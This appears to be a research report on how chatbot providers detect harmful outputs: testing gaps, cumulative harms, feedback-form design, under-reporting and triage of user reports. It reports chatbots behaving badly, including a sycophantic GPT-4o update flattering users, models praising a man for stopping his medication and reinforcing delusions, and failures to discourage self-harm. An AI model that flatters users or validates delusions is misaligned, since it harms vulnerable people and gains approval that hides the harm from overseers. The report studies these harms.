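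A test's mix of topics also affects how much risk it finds. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. A test with too many coding questions would understate this risk even if every question were realistic.

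Developers can reduce this mismatch by drawing on past conversations or running a small beta test, as Jones and colleagues suggest. But past use is a poor guide to how people will use a more capable model, because they start using it for new things. Attackers also adapt to each new model.

### A harm that nobody wrote a test for

The sycophantic GPT-4o update probably flattered real users in the A/B test's conversations, but no evaluation scored flattery. More realistic prompts alone would therefore not have caught the problem.

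OpenAI considers such gaps unavoidable. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that theory cannot predict every problem and that developers "must test systems in the real world", releasing gradually and learning as they go. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, which it tests less extensively than the severe risks it already tracks.

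The argument is sound in that nobody can write a test for every possible failure. But it's also convenient for a company that wants to release products, and it doesn't excuse leaving out any particular test. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the update, so they could have written a test for it. Learning from release also means some users suffer the harm before the developer learns anything.

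### Harm that builds up over time

Testing misses some harms because no single reply is bad enough to fail. *AI Psychosis* (2026) warns that individually harmless replies can together reinforce a delusion, while most safety research looks at single prompts. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* compares this to a slow computer intrusion in which the attacker keeps each step too small to set off an alarm. For example, a checker that blocks only replies scoring above 8 out of 10 for danger will let through a thousand replies that score 6.

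A model's replies can also change as a conversation gets longer. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of real conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, and scored how newer models answered. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time in the standard version of the test, and 41.1% of the time when the researchers included 350 more of the earlier messages.

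The standard version used at most 20 messages because the team had to remove personal details by hand, which was not feasible for very long conversations, and because longer inputs made the test much more expensive. Other developers who want to test with real conversations will face the same problems.

Harm that appears later in the user's life is even harder to detect, because it may leave no trace in any conversation. Someone may follow a chatbot's advice about a marriage, regret it a year later and never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues looked for expressions of regret and for actions based on false beliefs, but privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, and they think they probably undercounted both.

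### When harm depends on the user's history

Many chatbots now remember past conversations and adapt to each user, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. Even the same answer may harm one person and not the other. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that these differences undermine audits, in which researchers probe a system for harmful behaviour.

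Cha identifies three assumptions behind many audits. The first is that auditors can specify a harm outside real use, usually by testing a system with no memory of the user. The second is that members of a group, such as a race or gender, experience harm in the same way. The third is that harm is fixed, but a person's view of it can change. For instance, a user might at first enjoy food suggestions based on their culture and later see them as stereotyping.

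Cha argues that responding with more personalisation, so that the system learns what each user finds harmful, would put most of the work on people whose views differ from the system's defaults. They would get more bad answers and have to correct them, with no assurance that the corrections would work. They might also have to reveal more about themselves. A system that guesses about its users can also fall back on stereotypes. Cha cites earlier research in which GPT was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to people whose names are associated with Black Americans.

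This position paper reports no new data, so it doesn't show how many harms ordinary audits miss. It also covers only "experiential harms", which users can identify themselves and feel bad about. That definition excludes a user who is delighted with a chatbot that confirms their delusion. Cha also leaves aside slurs and openly abusive content, on which people broadly agree. The argument is most persuasive for ambiguous replies, where a tester using an account with no history can't tell whether the user would object.

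### Longer simulations and broader testers

Developers might reply that better tests could fill these gaps. Software can simulate a user for as many turns as the developer will pay for, and simulating 600,000 conversations is much easier than recruiting that many volunteers. *SimulatorArena* (2025) finds that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when evaluating how a chatbot helps with a task over several turns.

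Researchers have also simulated vulnerable people. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combines five psychological vulnerabilities with six things the user might want from the conversation, and uses an automated judge to score the chatbot on 39 kinds of behaviour. In *SimAI* (2026), simulated vulnerable users triggered failures similar to those that experts had found by playing such users themselves. This is good evidence that simulation can find some harms before release, including ones that take several turns to appear.

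Testing before release gives weaker evidence about harms like those users have reported. One framework, which scores 39 behaviours, stops each conversation after at most ten turns, whereas some delusional spirals lasted for weeks. It doesn't score harms outside those 39. *SimAI* does not establish whether its results apply to real conversations.

Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that they were too polite and volunteered too much information, which created an "easy mode" for the AI agents. The agents completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with human users and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Better simulators may narrow the gap. *TRACER* (2026) reports that a model trained to imitate customers came closer to real ones, with their typos and unfinished sentences, than general-purpose models did.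 But imitating an impatient customer is probably easier than imitating someone who is slowly losing touch with reality.

Even replaying real conversations may understate the harm. In the transcripts that Moore and colleagues used, 86.2% of the chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviour of the kinds they scored. Most of those replies came from GPT-4o, but when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same material, the figure was 50.3%. Some of the drop is to be expected because they had deliberately picked harmful conversations. They also suggest that the original product's memory and system prompt, which the replay lacked, may have made its replies worse.

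Broader groups of testers can help where simulations are weak, because people draw on their own experiences. Cha points to earlier studies in which users found harms that professionals had overlooked, such as image generators that left out disabled people. She complains that such projects usually consult people only once, during design or after the fact, and then reduce their disagreements to a single account of the harm.

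Developers can add testers more easily than they can extend testing. If a harm takes a year to appear, they must either delay the release by a year or accept that the evidence will come afterwards. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) considers the objection that long studies are expensive and delay useful products. It proposes that the amount of evidence needed should depend on the product, with much more for a permanent personal adviser than for a tool that does one isolated task. It also proposes that providers state which groups they studied and for how long.

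A limited release might be the best compromise. If the imaginary service opened a new model to 1% of its traffic for a day, it would have a million real conversations and about five cases of the harm. That would largely solve the problem of rarity. But if the developer had no test for the harm, finding those five cases among a million transcripts would depend on one of the five users noticing that something was wrong and having a way to report it.

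## How do products ask for feedback, and what does the form leave out?

A user who notices a harmful output can usually report it through a small form beside the chatbot's answer. How much the developer learns depends on that form. The fullest version has seven parts: an entry point, such as a thumbs-down icon; a scope (one answer, a whole chat or the entire product); a menu of preset categories; a free-text box; an automatically attached transcript; a privacy notice; and a confirmation that the feedback arrived. Many products have only some of these.

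### A study of 40 products

Few researchers have studied feedback forms. Frik and colleagues studied them with eBay in three stages. They first inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found a way to give feedback in 32, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. Yelp's AI assistant and one of eBay's own tools had none.

Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each assessed three products against 11 heuristics, or rules of thumb for good design. One was that people should easily see where to start. Another was that the form should invite comments on ethical problems as well as accuracy.

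The researchers then built a prototype form and interviewed 13 eBay users. They gave each person an imaginary problem with one of eBay's AI features, such as a biased or offensive answer, and watched them think aloud as they tried to report it.

The study covers only free products in English, as they were around March 2025, and all the experts came from one company. The 13 users were aged 36 to 70, and five of them used eBay's AI features less than once a year. Because the problems were imaginary, the interviews are better evidence of where people look for a feedback button than of whether they would press it. The paper mostly refers to "some" or "most" participants without giving counts. eBay employed two authors, funded the work of the other two, and edited the manuscript to keep confidential information out. The two outside authors ran the interviews on their own to reduce bias.

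### Finding the button

Every participant noticed the thumbs icons when the icons were below the answer, and those reporting an unhelpful answer chose them easily. But some participants whose problem seemed more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, at first passed over the icons, especially if they thought the thumbs were just a simple vote. They looked in menus for a way to report the problem or contact customer support. Some expected, or at least wanted, to tell the chatbot itself, as Brooks did with ChatGPT.

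When a provider puts its harm report behind the thumb, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT, people who think the thumb is just for voting will never see the report option. Frik and colleagues recommend also putting a "Report a problem" option in a menu. When they tested a flag icon next to the thumbs, some participants couldn't tell how it differed from thumbs down.

Other entry points were hard to find. In some products the user had to hover a mouse over the answer, or press and hold it on a phone, before any icon appeared. Some mobile versions had no way to give feedback, though their web versions did.

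Where a user reports a problem gives reviewers a first hint of how seriously the user took it, since someone who searches for a separate reporting page probably thinks the problem matters. If a product receives no reports of harmful answers, that may be because users didn't find where to send them.

A plain invitation to give feedback might help. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), 1,503 American adults highlighted the phrases they liked and disliked in sample notices about AI. They responded well to being told they could flag results they believed were wrong, harmful or questionable, and poorly to general warnings that AI makes mistakes. Liking a sentence in a survey is weak evidence that someone will act on it, but adding the sentence takes a provider very little effort.

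### One answer or a whole conversation

A feedback form's scope determines which output a reviewer opens first. Many of the forms that Frik and colleagues inspected covered a single answer, and very few covered an entire chat. Even on simple screens, participants disagreed about whether they were rating the answer in front of them or the whole feature, so a reviewer can easily blame the wrong output.

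Microsoft recommends putting a reporting control on every output that users can rate individually. Such a control works better for reporting a generated image than a delusion like Brooks's, which grew over three weeks.

ChatGPT also has a form for reporting a whole conversation, but only one that someone has shared through a link. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, the reporter chooses the type of issue and describes it, without needing to sign in. A worried sister could therefore report her brother's conversation if he had sent her the link.

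### What travels with the complaint

An attached transcript lets a reviewer check the user's description and see what led up to the bad answer. The products that Frik and colleagues examined mostly didn't explain whether they would send the last prompt or the entire chat, or whether they would include the user's identity. Microsoft suggests the wording "When you submit feedback, the prompt and response are included." This is clear, but a developer who collects only one prompt and one response can't see a harm that developed over many exchanges.

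Users are unlikely to supply the missing context themselves. Most participants in the eBay study thought a screenshot option could be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't use it, and some assumed the company's records would already have the context. If the software doesn't attach the conversation, the reviewer will often have to do without it.

The privacy notice sets out what reviewers may read and how the company may use it. Mistral AI tells users that by reporting content they give it the right to access their input and the output to improve its services. The right applies worldwide and lasts as long as the relevant intellectual property rights. A person whose chat concerns suicidal thoughts might reasonably decide not to send the report after reading this. The eBay participants were mostly untroubled by the notice they saw, and some wanted to include their user ID so that eBay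 could ask them questions, but their imaginary chats were about shopping. In several products, the notice appeared only after the user had clicked a thumb and the software had sent the vote.

A confirmation is mainly for the user, but it also affects the quality of the feedback reviewers receive. Some products gave no lasting sign that the feedback had arrived, so an unsure user might send it twice or skip the form next time. In others, choosing a category sent the form immediately, so users who had meant to explain their choice couldn't, and the reviewer got only the category. The prototype included a brief thank-you message with an "Unsend" link, which lets people withdraw accidental reports before they distort the data. Many participants didn't notice the link until the interviewer pointed it out.

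### Missing categories for harm and bias

Every menu of problems that Frik and colleagues found had options for the quality of the answer, such as its relevance, accuracy or tone. Only some included options for harm, bias or offensive content. Some products placed these in a submenu, and others offered just one or two. Frik and colleagues argue that users who see no such option may not realise that the company wants to hear about these problems, or even that AI can cause them.

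Microsoft's guidance lists six kinds of harm, including biased output and overreliance, which means trusting an answer without checking it. Its sample feedback menu has two options about sources but none about bias or overreliance. A user reporting either problem could choose "Unsafe or problematic content" or "Other", and someone would then have to work out which harm they meant.

Adding the missing words doesn't fully solve the problem, because users may understand them differently from the developer. Participants in the eBay study mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and didn't think of harassment. Some couldn't see how "Stereotyping or bias" would apply to eBay. They also doubted they could judge whether something broke copyright or privacy law. Those who chose the bias option or "Harmful or unsafe" tended to choose "Offensive or inappropriate" as well, so Frik and colleagues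 recommend replacing the three options with "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful".

The merger is sensible for an online shop, but it makes new harms harder to find, since a reply that endangers someone's health would be put in the same category as a crude joke. Another of their recommendations is more useful for finding harms. They advise providers to track which categories people choose and perhaps drop the unpopular ones, but to keep those for harm and bias even if people rarely use them.

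### The older critique of flags

Social media's buttons for reporting posts, known as flags, drew similar complaints earlier. In *What is a flag for?*, Crawford and Gillespie (2014) called the flag "a thin form of communication". On Vine, a service for short videos, one click sent the complaint, and the user couldn't give a reason or withdraw it. YouTube let users give much more detail, with menus, submenus, a place to mark the moment in the video, and a text box limited to 500 characters.

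Crawford and Gillespie criticized even the longer menus, because each site built its menu around its own idea of bad content. The photo site Flickr asked members to rate how explicit their pictures were, so anyone who flagged a picture could say only that its rating was wrong, not that it should come down. Across the sites, people had little room to show how strongly they objected or to dispute the rules, and no site had a flag for content that was troubling but worth keeping.

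In one of their cases, a man posted a picture on Facebook of two men kissing in the British soap opera *EastEnders*. Several users flagged it as graphic sexual content and Facebook removed it, then restored it and apologised after a public row. The flags recorded a category that plainly didn't fit, but not what the users objected to. A moderator who had read their reasons might have seen the mistake sooner.

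Crawford and Gillespie also argue that vague flags are useful to a platform because it can cite them as the will of its users whether it removes a post or keeps it. AI providers have the same temptation with approval ratings. Thousands of people can flag the same video, so the number of flags is informative even without reasons. But usually only one person sees a given chatbot answer, so there is no comparable count and that person's reason matters more.

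*Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of social media users who flag posts, says that platforms often design flags without adequately considering those users' needs.

*Classification and Its Consequences for Online Harassment* (Blackwell, Dimond and colleagues, 2017) criticizes reporting tools for assuming that users are uniform and ignoring individual experience. A reporting menu written for the average user may have no option that describes what happened to someone else.

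### What ChatGPT users write about

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it said it wanted feedback to help "uncover and understand novel risks". It also ran a competition until the end of that year in which people described possible harms in their own words for a chance to win $500 in API credits.

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe how ChatGPT's request for feedback narrowed. By May 2023, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down opened a text box, with checkboxes based on the idea that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. A year later, users who clicked thumbs down saw a list of categories instead of the text box.

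In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users recruited through social media, online forums and a paid survey site. 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and 29% had written a comment. These figures can't be generalized to all ChatGPT users, because the researchers were looking for people who had given feedback.

The 152 people who had written comments gave their reasons for doing so the last time. Each reason scored one point, and a person's main reason scored two. Contributing to AI development came first with 159 points, followed by comments on a particular use (94), technical faults (74) and ideas for new features (73). Social or ethical concerns scored 32, the lowest of the named reasons. Only 17 of the 152 had heard back from OpenAI.

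Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the design encourages individual comments on performance and discourages collective concerns. Each user comments on an answer to their own prompt, and can't discuss it with other users through the form or revise the comment later. People who don't use ChatGPT can't comment this way, even if it affects them. The form also gives a group of teachers no way to raise a shared concern about the chatbot's effect on their pupils' writing. Cooper and Zafiroglu think that recruiting more people to use the existing buttons wouldn't help. They want companies to hold continuing discussions with affected groups about what these models are for.

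The survey doesn't establish that the design caused the pattern. It had no comparison group using a different form, and users may encounter more technical faults than ethical problems. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, all were early users of ChatGPT, and they reported their own behaviour from memory.

The argument about collective concerns depends less on the survey, because anyone can check it against the form. It also matters more for some harms, such as bias. According to Microsoft's guidance, bias often doesn't show in a single output and may emerge only across many users. Suppose a chatbot suggests lower salary requests to women than to men. Each woman sees a polite answer with a plausible figure, and has no reason to complain until she compares it with a man's.

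### Presets or free text

Preset categories make reports easy to sort. The eBay participants liked them because they were quick to use, and because they thought a labelled complaint was more likely to reach the right team. Software can count thousands of labels and prioritize urgent reports. But the provider has to write the list in advance, so it consists of problems the provider already knows about. A user with a problem that isn't on the list has to choose the nearest match, choose "Other" or leave without reporting it.

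Users can describe a harm that nobody has listed if a form accepts free text, but they have to write the description and someone has to read it. Frik and colleagues found that several open questions in a row made a form look long, while a box of two or three lines seemed to suggest that the answer should be short. Some forms offered "Other" without a text box, which gave some of the experts the impression that the company wanted only predictable answers.

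Small wording choices in a feedback form can lead users to leave out the most useful part of a report. Some participants thought a text box labelled "Do you have any other feedback?" was only for problems missing from the menu. Someone who read it that way and had chosen "Harmful" would leave the box blank, so the reviewer would not learn what the harm was.

Frik and colleagues recommend combining six to eight presets, with "Other" at the end, and a reasonably large text box that users can fill in regardless of which presets they choose. People should be able to pick several presets or none. Several participants believed a company was more likely to use feedback that had both a category for sorting and a description for detail.

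This is a good compromise, but the menu still comes first, and people who have just read a list of problems may describe theirs in the list's terms. A provider that cared most about unfamiliar harms could put the text box above the menu, though it would probably receive fewer completed forms, since many people would rather tap than type. Alternatively, it could keep the quick form under each answer and put the open question on a separate page for serious problems, where some of the eBay participants went looking.

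### One incident, three kinds of feedback

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his medication, and it replies that it is proud of him. He later regrets stopping and goes back to complain. The table compares three ways he could complain, assuming the software doesn't attach the conversation to his complaint.

| | Thumbs-down | "Harmful" preset | Written account |
|---|---|---|---|
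| What he sends | One click under the reply | A click and a category | "I said I'd stopped my tablets and it said it was proud of me. It never asked if my doctor knew. I was off them for nine days." |
| What a reviewer learns | He disliked the reply | He thinks the reply could hurt someone | The chatbot praised a risky decision and didn't question it, and he went nine days without treatment |
| What the reviewer still doesn't know | Whether the reply was dangerous, wrong or just too long | What the harm was, and who suffered it | Whether the account is accurate, and whether he would have stayed off the tablets anyway |
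| Where it probably goes | A count of disliked replies | A queue with threats, insults and other harmful content | A pile of text that somebody has to read |

Attaching the conversation would improve all three kinds of feedback. With the thumbs-down, a reviewer could find the sentence about being proud, but would first have to pick this chat out of all the other disliked ones and then guess what the man objected to. He might only have found the tone gushing. The preset would make the chat easier to find and rule out a complaint about style. With the written account, the reviewer could check the man's version against the chatbot's words.

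The nine days without tablets would still appear only in what he wrote, because they happened after the chat ended. He might well have pressed thumbs up on the day of the praise.

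## Who reports a harmful output, and who does not?

A provider can count the reports it receives, but it also needs to know how many harmful outputs lie behind them. Reporting works as a chain, and it loses cases at each link:

*expected reports = harmful outputs × chance of recognising the harm × chance of reporting it once recognised*

The imaginary chatbot service produces 500 harmful outputs a day. If users recognise the harm in 20% of cases, 100 people know that something went wrong. If 1% of them report it, the provider receives an average of one report a day, and none on about 37% of days.

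Very different harms can produce the same count, as in these invented examples.

| Harm | Harmful outputs a day | Recognised | Reported, if recognised | Expected reports a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovoked racist insult | 10 | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| Wrong dose of a medicine | 500 | 20% | 1% | 1 |
| Praise that feeds a delusion | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 1 |

A provider that ranked these harms by number of reports would treat them as equal, although the last is 10,000 times as common as the first. Trends in reports can also mislead. If a new design makes the report button easier to find, reports may double while the harm stays equally common.

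### Under-reporting in medicine

Researchers can sometimes count drug side effects independently and compare the total with the number reported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which the median under-reporting rate was 94%.

Even severe harms can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study that found 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years. Only 4% had reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file. So 27 reports would mean about 675 cases at the Canadian rate, but about 38 at the Australian rate.

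The 94% figure mostly describes health professionals, who are trained to recognise side effects. Chatbot users have no equivalent training, though pressing a button is less work than filling in a medical form. The figure shows how large the gap between reports and cases can be, but a provider shouldn't use it to estimate the number of cases from its own reports.

### How often chatbot users give feedback

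Doctors using an AI scribe left written comments on 0.93% of appointments, and some of those comments were praise. Implicit feedback in ordinary chats is much more common. *WildReward* (2026) examined what users typed after 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. About 17% of these messages contained negative feedback, such as pointing out an error, and 82% were neutral, which leaves roughly 1% for praise.

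Liu and colleagues found far more feedback in the same collection. Of the 34 WildChat conversations they labelled by hand, 30 contained feedback in the user's second message. In LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models, 43 of 74 did.

Much of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback, whereas *WildReward* treats relevant follow-up questions as neutral. The hand-labelled sample is also tiny, and its labellers scored only 0.70 for agreement on whether a message contained feedback at all, where 1 is perfect agreement.

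Neither figure measures how often people report harm. Someone who asks the chatbot to label the y-axis of a graph is dissatisfied but not harmed. Some complaints are also unjustified, such as those about a correct refusal. But refusals don't explain most of the negative feedback. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before negative feedback as before other messages.

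A low reporting rate makes a harm hard to measure, but a provider can still discover it from the few clear reports it receives. The problem is more serious when a harm mainly affects users who almost never report, because it can become very common before the provider hears of it.

### People who like the output

The January 2026 study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues gives the best evidence on satisfied users. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the researchers rated each conversation's potential to cause these problems.

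A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose test, because one level can separate "mild" from "moderate". Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted value judgements in about one conversation in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about one in 6,000.

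The researchers then applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held across topics, from relationships to health.

When the transcript suggested that harm had already happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Approval was well below average in conversations with signs of such actions, or of value judgements that weren't the user's own. Part of that drop is to be expected, because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify these cases. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average.

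These are correlations in a self-selected group. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Still, reviewers who read only the conversations that users disliked will find fewer of these cases than if they picked rated conversations at random.

The share of rated conversations that were troubling grew over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Claude may have become more harmful, or people may have begun to confide in it more. Anthropic also suggests that as models improve, users have fewer basic mistakes to complain about. In that case, the troubling share could grow even if the number of troubling conversations didn't.

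### People in crisis or convinced by a delusion

Sharma and colleagues report that most users who acted on a false belief went on believing it. Some had ended relationships, moved home or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them. Those who still believed had no more reason to report a reply than Allan Brooks did while he believed in his formula.

A person in acute crisis may know that a reply was bad and still not report it. The most vulnerable users in the Claude study often faced several emergencies at once, such as bereavement, illness and the loss of their housing. Filling in a feedback form would probably be a low priority for them, but this is a guess, because a transcript can't show who thought about complaining and gave up.

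### People with no word for what happened

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for the disadvantage people suffer when their society lacks the concepts they need to make sense of their experience. Her best-known example is sexual harassment before it had a name. In 1974 the journalist Lin Farley was teaching a course on women and work at Cornell University when she learned in a discussion that every woman in the class had left or lost a job because of men's behaviour. She could find no description of the problem in the literature.

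Fricker's idea only partly fits AI harms. She is concerned with gaps in shared concepts that exist because less powerful groups have had little say in shaping them, whereas nobody may have a word for a new kind of AI harm, including the developer. In both cases, a user who has no name for the problem may put it down to their own oversensitivity and not report it. Farley's students saw the pattern when they compared their stories, which users can't do through a private feedback form.

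People are also more likely to recognize a problem when it is visible in the output. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* surveyed 960 American adults using 24 scenarios, most of them about a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware of visible failures, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as in how a developer collects data. The survey asked people to think about failures, so it probably overstates how many they would notice while busy with a task.

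### People who doubt that anyone reads reports

Some patients stop reporting side effects because nobody responded to their earlier reports. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023) found this and other reasons in a review of 13 studies, *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*. The most common reason was ignorance, which appeared in ten studies. For example, patients hadn't recognised a side effect or didn't know they could report it. Six studies found complacency, such as a belief that doctors already know about a drug's serious side effects by the time it goes on sale. Six found that people thought reporting was too much work, forgot to do it or put it off.

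ChatGPT users have similar reasons for doubt. Few of the commenters Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed had heard back from OpenAI, and Brooks got only generic replies.

Three of the medical studies found a link between education and reporting, and in all three the more educated patients were more likely to report. Results for age conflicted. If AI reports follow the same pattern, harms that mainly affect less educated people will look rarer than they are. The medical evidence is limited, though, because none of the 13 studies described the people who did not respond to it, so the studies may have missed the patients least inclined to report.

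### People harmed by someone else's use

The person harmed often never used the AI system. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases and found that most harmed people other than the user. Two researchers labelled each incident by who was harmed, what the harm was and what had gone wrong.

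Harms to autonomy, mainly impersonation, were the most common, and all but one affected people or organisations other than the user. In 198 of the 499 incidents, someone had used AI maliciously, for example to defraud a company with a fake video of its executive or to make pornographic images of a person without their knowledge. As with the medical spam produced with GPT-3, the user is satisfied with the output, while the victim never sees a feedback button and may not know which product made the image.

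Li and colleagues also identified a harm they call "overburdening ecosystems", which was missing from the earlier taxonomies they reviewed. For example, some magazines closed their online submission portals because AI-generated stories had overwhelmed the editors. The people who submitted those stories probably had no complaint about the chatbot, so even a large number of user ratings and reports would have been a poor way to discover this harm.

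Press coverage and public interest affect what reaches the databases, so the 499 incidents are not a representative sample. Li and colleagues warn that sensational cases such as deepfakes may be over-represented. Both databases also define an incident as a single event. This tends to exclude slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot, and those harms may fall largely on users. When the outcome was unclear, the researchers assumed the worst. For example, after a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake.

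The finding may also apply less to chatbots than to image and voice generators. Only 219 of the incidents involved text generators. Malicious use was the most common cause of harm for every other kind of output. Invented facts were a prominent cause for text, and the most frequent cause of harm to users themselves. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI, but the earlier team used a language model to label the incidents, so the method may explain some of it.

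### Asking users directly

A provider could ask a random sample of users whether anything went wrong. This would reach people who never look for a report form and help show how many harms users notice but don't report.

*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the drug side effects that people reported unprompted with those found in an active surveillance study, adjusting both for the number of doses. In the same way, if a chatbot survey found a harm in 50 of every 10,000 conversations and users had reported it in one of every 10,000, the provider could estimate that about 2% of recognised cases led to a report.

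Surveys need a very large number of invitations to find rare harms. On the imaginary service, one conversation in 200,000 is harmful. The largest study in the medical review by Costa and colleagues was an online survey with a response rate of 6%. At that rate, the provider would need to invite users from about 3.3 million conversations to expect one reply about a harmful one. If users recognise only 20% of cases, it would need nearly 17 million invitations to expect one useful answer. The ordinary report button produces one useful report a day without interrupting anybody.

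A survey also can't make people recognise a harm, but asking them later might help. A man who is pleased with a message to his ex-partner may feel differently a week after sending it. The low ratings for regretted actions in the Claude study suggest that providers should ask some users later what happened, instead of asking right away whether they liked the answer.

### Reading a random sample

Reviewers who read a random sample of conversations don't depend on users to recognise or report harms, and they can also estimate how common a harm is. A sample of 1.5 million conversations, the size used in the Claude study, would contain seven or eight cases of a harm that occurs once in 200,000 conversations.

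Someone still has to recognise those cases. The Claude study's first filter kept almost 90% of conversations with a moderate or severe problem, but it had instructions describing what to keep. It could keep a far smaller share of conversations involving a harm that nobody has described.

Grouping similar conversations from a sample can reveal patterns that researchers weren't looking for. Sharma and colleagues searched for users who treated Claude as a master or other authority. Their groups also included users who did the reverse, making Claude call them "Master" and act as a servant. The researchers regard these chats as classification errors, but say they might cause a different harm by inflating users' sense of their own authority. The example doesn't establish that such chats are harmful.

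Sampling conversations reveals little about harm that happens outside the chat. A transcript may contain a request for a realistic voice recording, but not the phone call in which a criminal used it. Reading private conversations also intrudes on users' privacy, which Sharma and colleagues reduced by having Clio show researchers summaries instead of the raw text.

### Hearing from relatives and clinicians

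A sister may notice that her brother has stopped sleeping and talks only about his discovery, while he believes everything is going well. Dai and colleagues include users' loved ones among the people whom a reporting system for ChatGPT could serve. Relatives can recognize harm that the user does not, but they may not have the conversation, and their account of it may be wrong.

Clinicians can add medical knowledge. Costa and colleagues explain that in drug safety, professionals provide more objective clinical information, while patients give more detail about how a side effect affects daily life. Drug regulators started with reports from professionals and later added reports from patients. AI providers started with users and could add clinicians. They shouldn't expect clinicians to report everything, since many drug reactions go unreported. Clinicians would also have to ask patients about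 chatbot use, and some of the vulnerable users in the Claude study appeared to hide their symptoms from the professionals treating them.

The people most dependent on a chatbot may have nobody to report harmful outputs for them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of conversations showing moderate or severe reliance on Claude involved users whose other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected.

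## How are reports and flagged outputs sorted for review?

A large provider receives more reports and flagged outputs than its staff can read, so it needs a procedure for choosing which to review. Providers publish only outlines of their procedures. A workable procedure has six steps, and the complaint from the man whose chatbot said it was proud of him for stopping his tablets can illustrate them.

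1. Remove duplicates and spam. Software merges copies of the same complaint and discards empty or automated ones. It should keep count of what it merges. Forty people who each received the same reply are forty pieces of evidence, while forty copies of one viral screenshot are one. Somebody should also check what the software discards. When Dai and colleagues grouped doctors' comments on an AI scribe, their software at first dismissed many safety problems as noise.
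2. Attach context. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time.
3. Estimate severity, scale and novelty. Severity is how badly the output could hurt someone, scale is how many people may be getting something similar, and novelty is how poorly the complaint fits the existing categories. The man's complaint is severe and fairly novel, and its scale is unknown.
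4. Route it to a specialist. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that software can pick out conversations about medicine, but an expert has to decide whether the advice was wrong. A doctor could judge the danger of nine days without tablets. Someone who studies how models behave might be quicker to notice the praise.
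5. Review it. OpenAI's reviewers decide whether a flagged user broke the rules or may commit violence, whether the case needs a closer look, or whether they can dismiss it. All of these outcomes concern the user's conduct. The man's complaint needs another one, for cases where the user did nothing wrong and the model did.
6. Record the decision, with the reason for it. This matters most for dismissals, because an analyst who later suspects a pattern will have to search through them.

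### Separate queues for urgent and unfamiliar cases

Combining the three estimates in step 3 into a single priority score can keep reviewers from seeing new kinds of harm. Suppose a provider multiplies the severity of the closest known category, out of 10, by the software's confidence in the match. A suicide threat might score 10 × 0.9 = 9, and an insult 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. The software has no category for dangerous praise, so it files the man's complaint under "tone", where it scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If reviewers only have time each day for reports that score above 3, nobody will ever read his complaint, because more insults arrive the next morning.

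OpenAI seems to have had a similar problem in early 2025, though it came from what staff were looking for rather than from a formula. Telegraph India's *What OpenAI did when some ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

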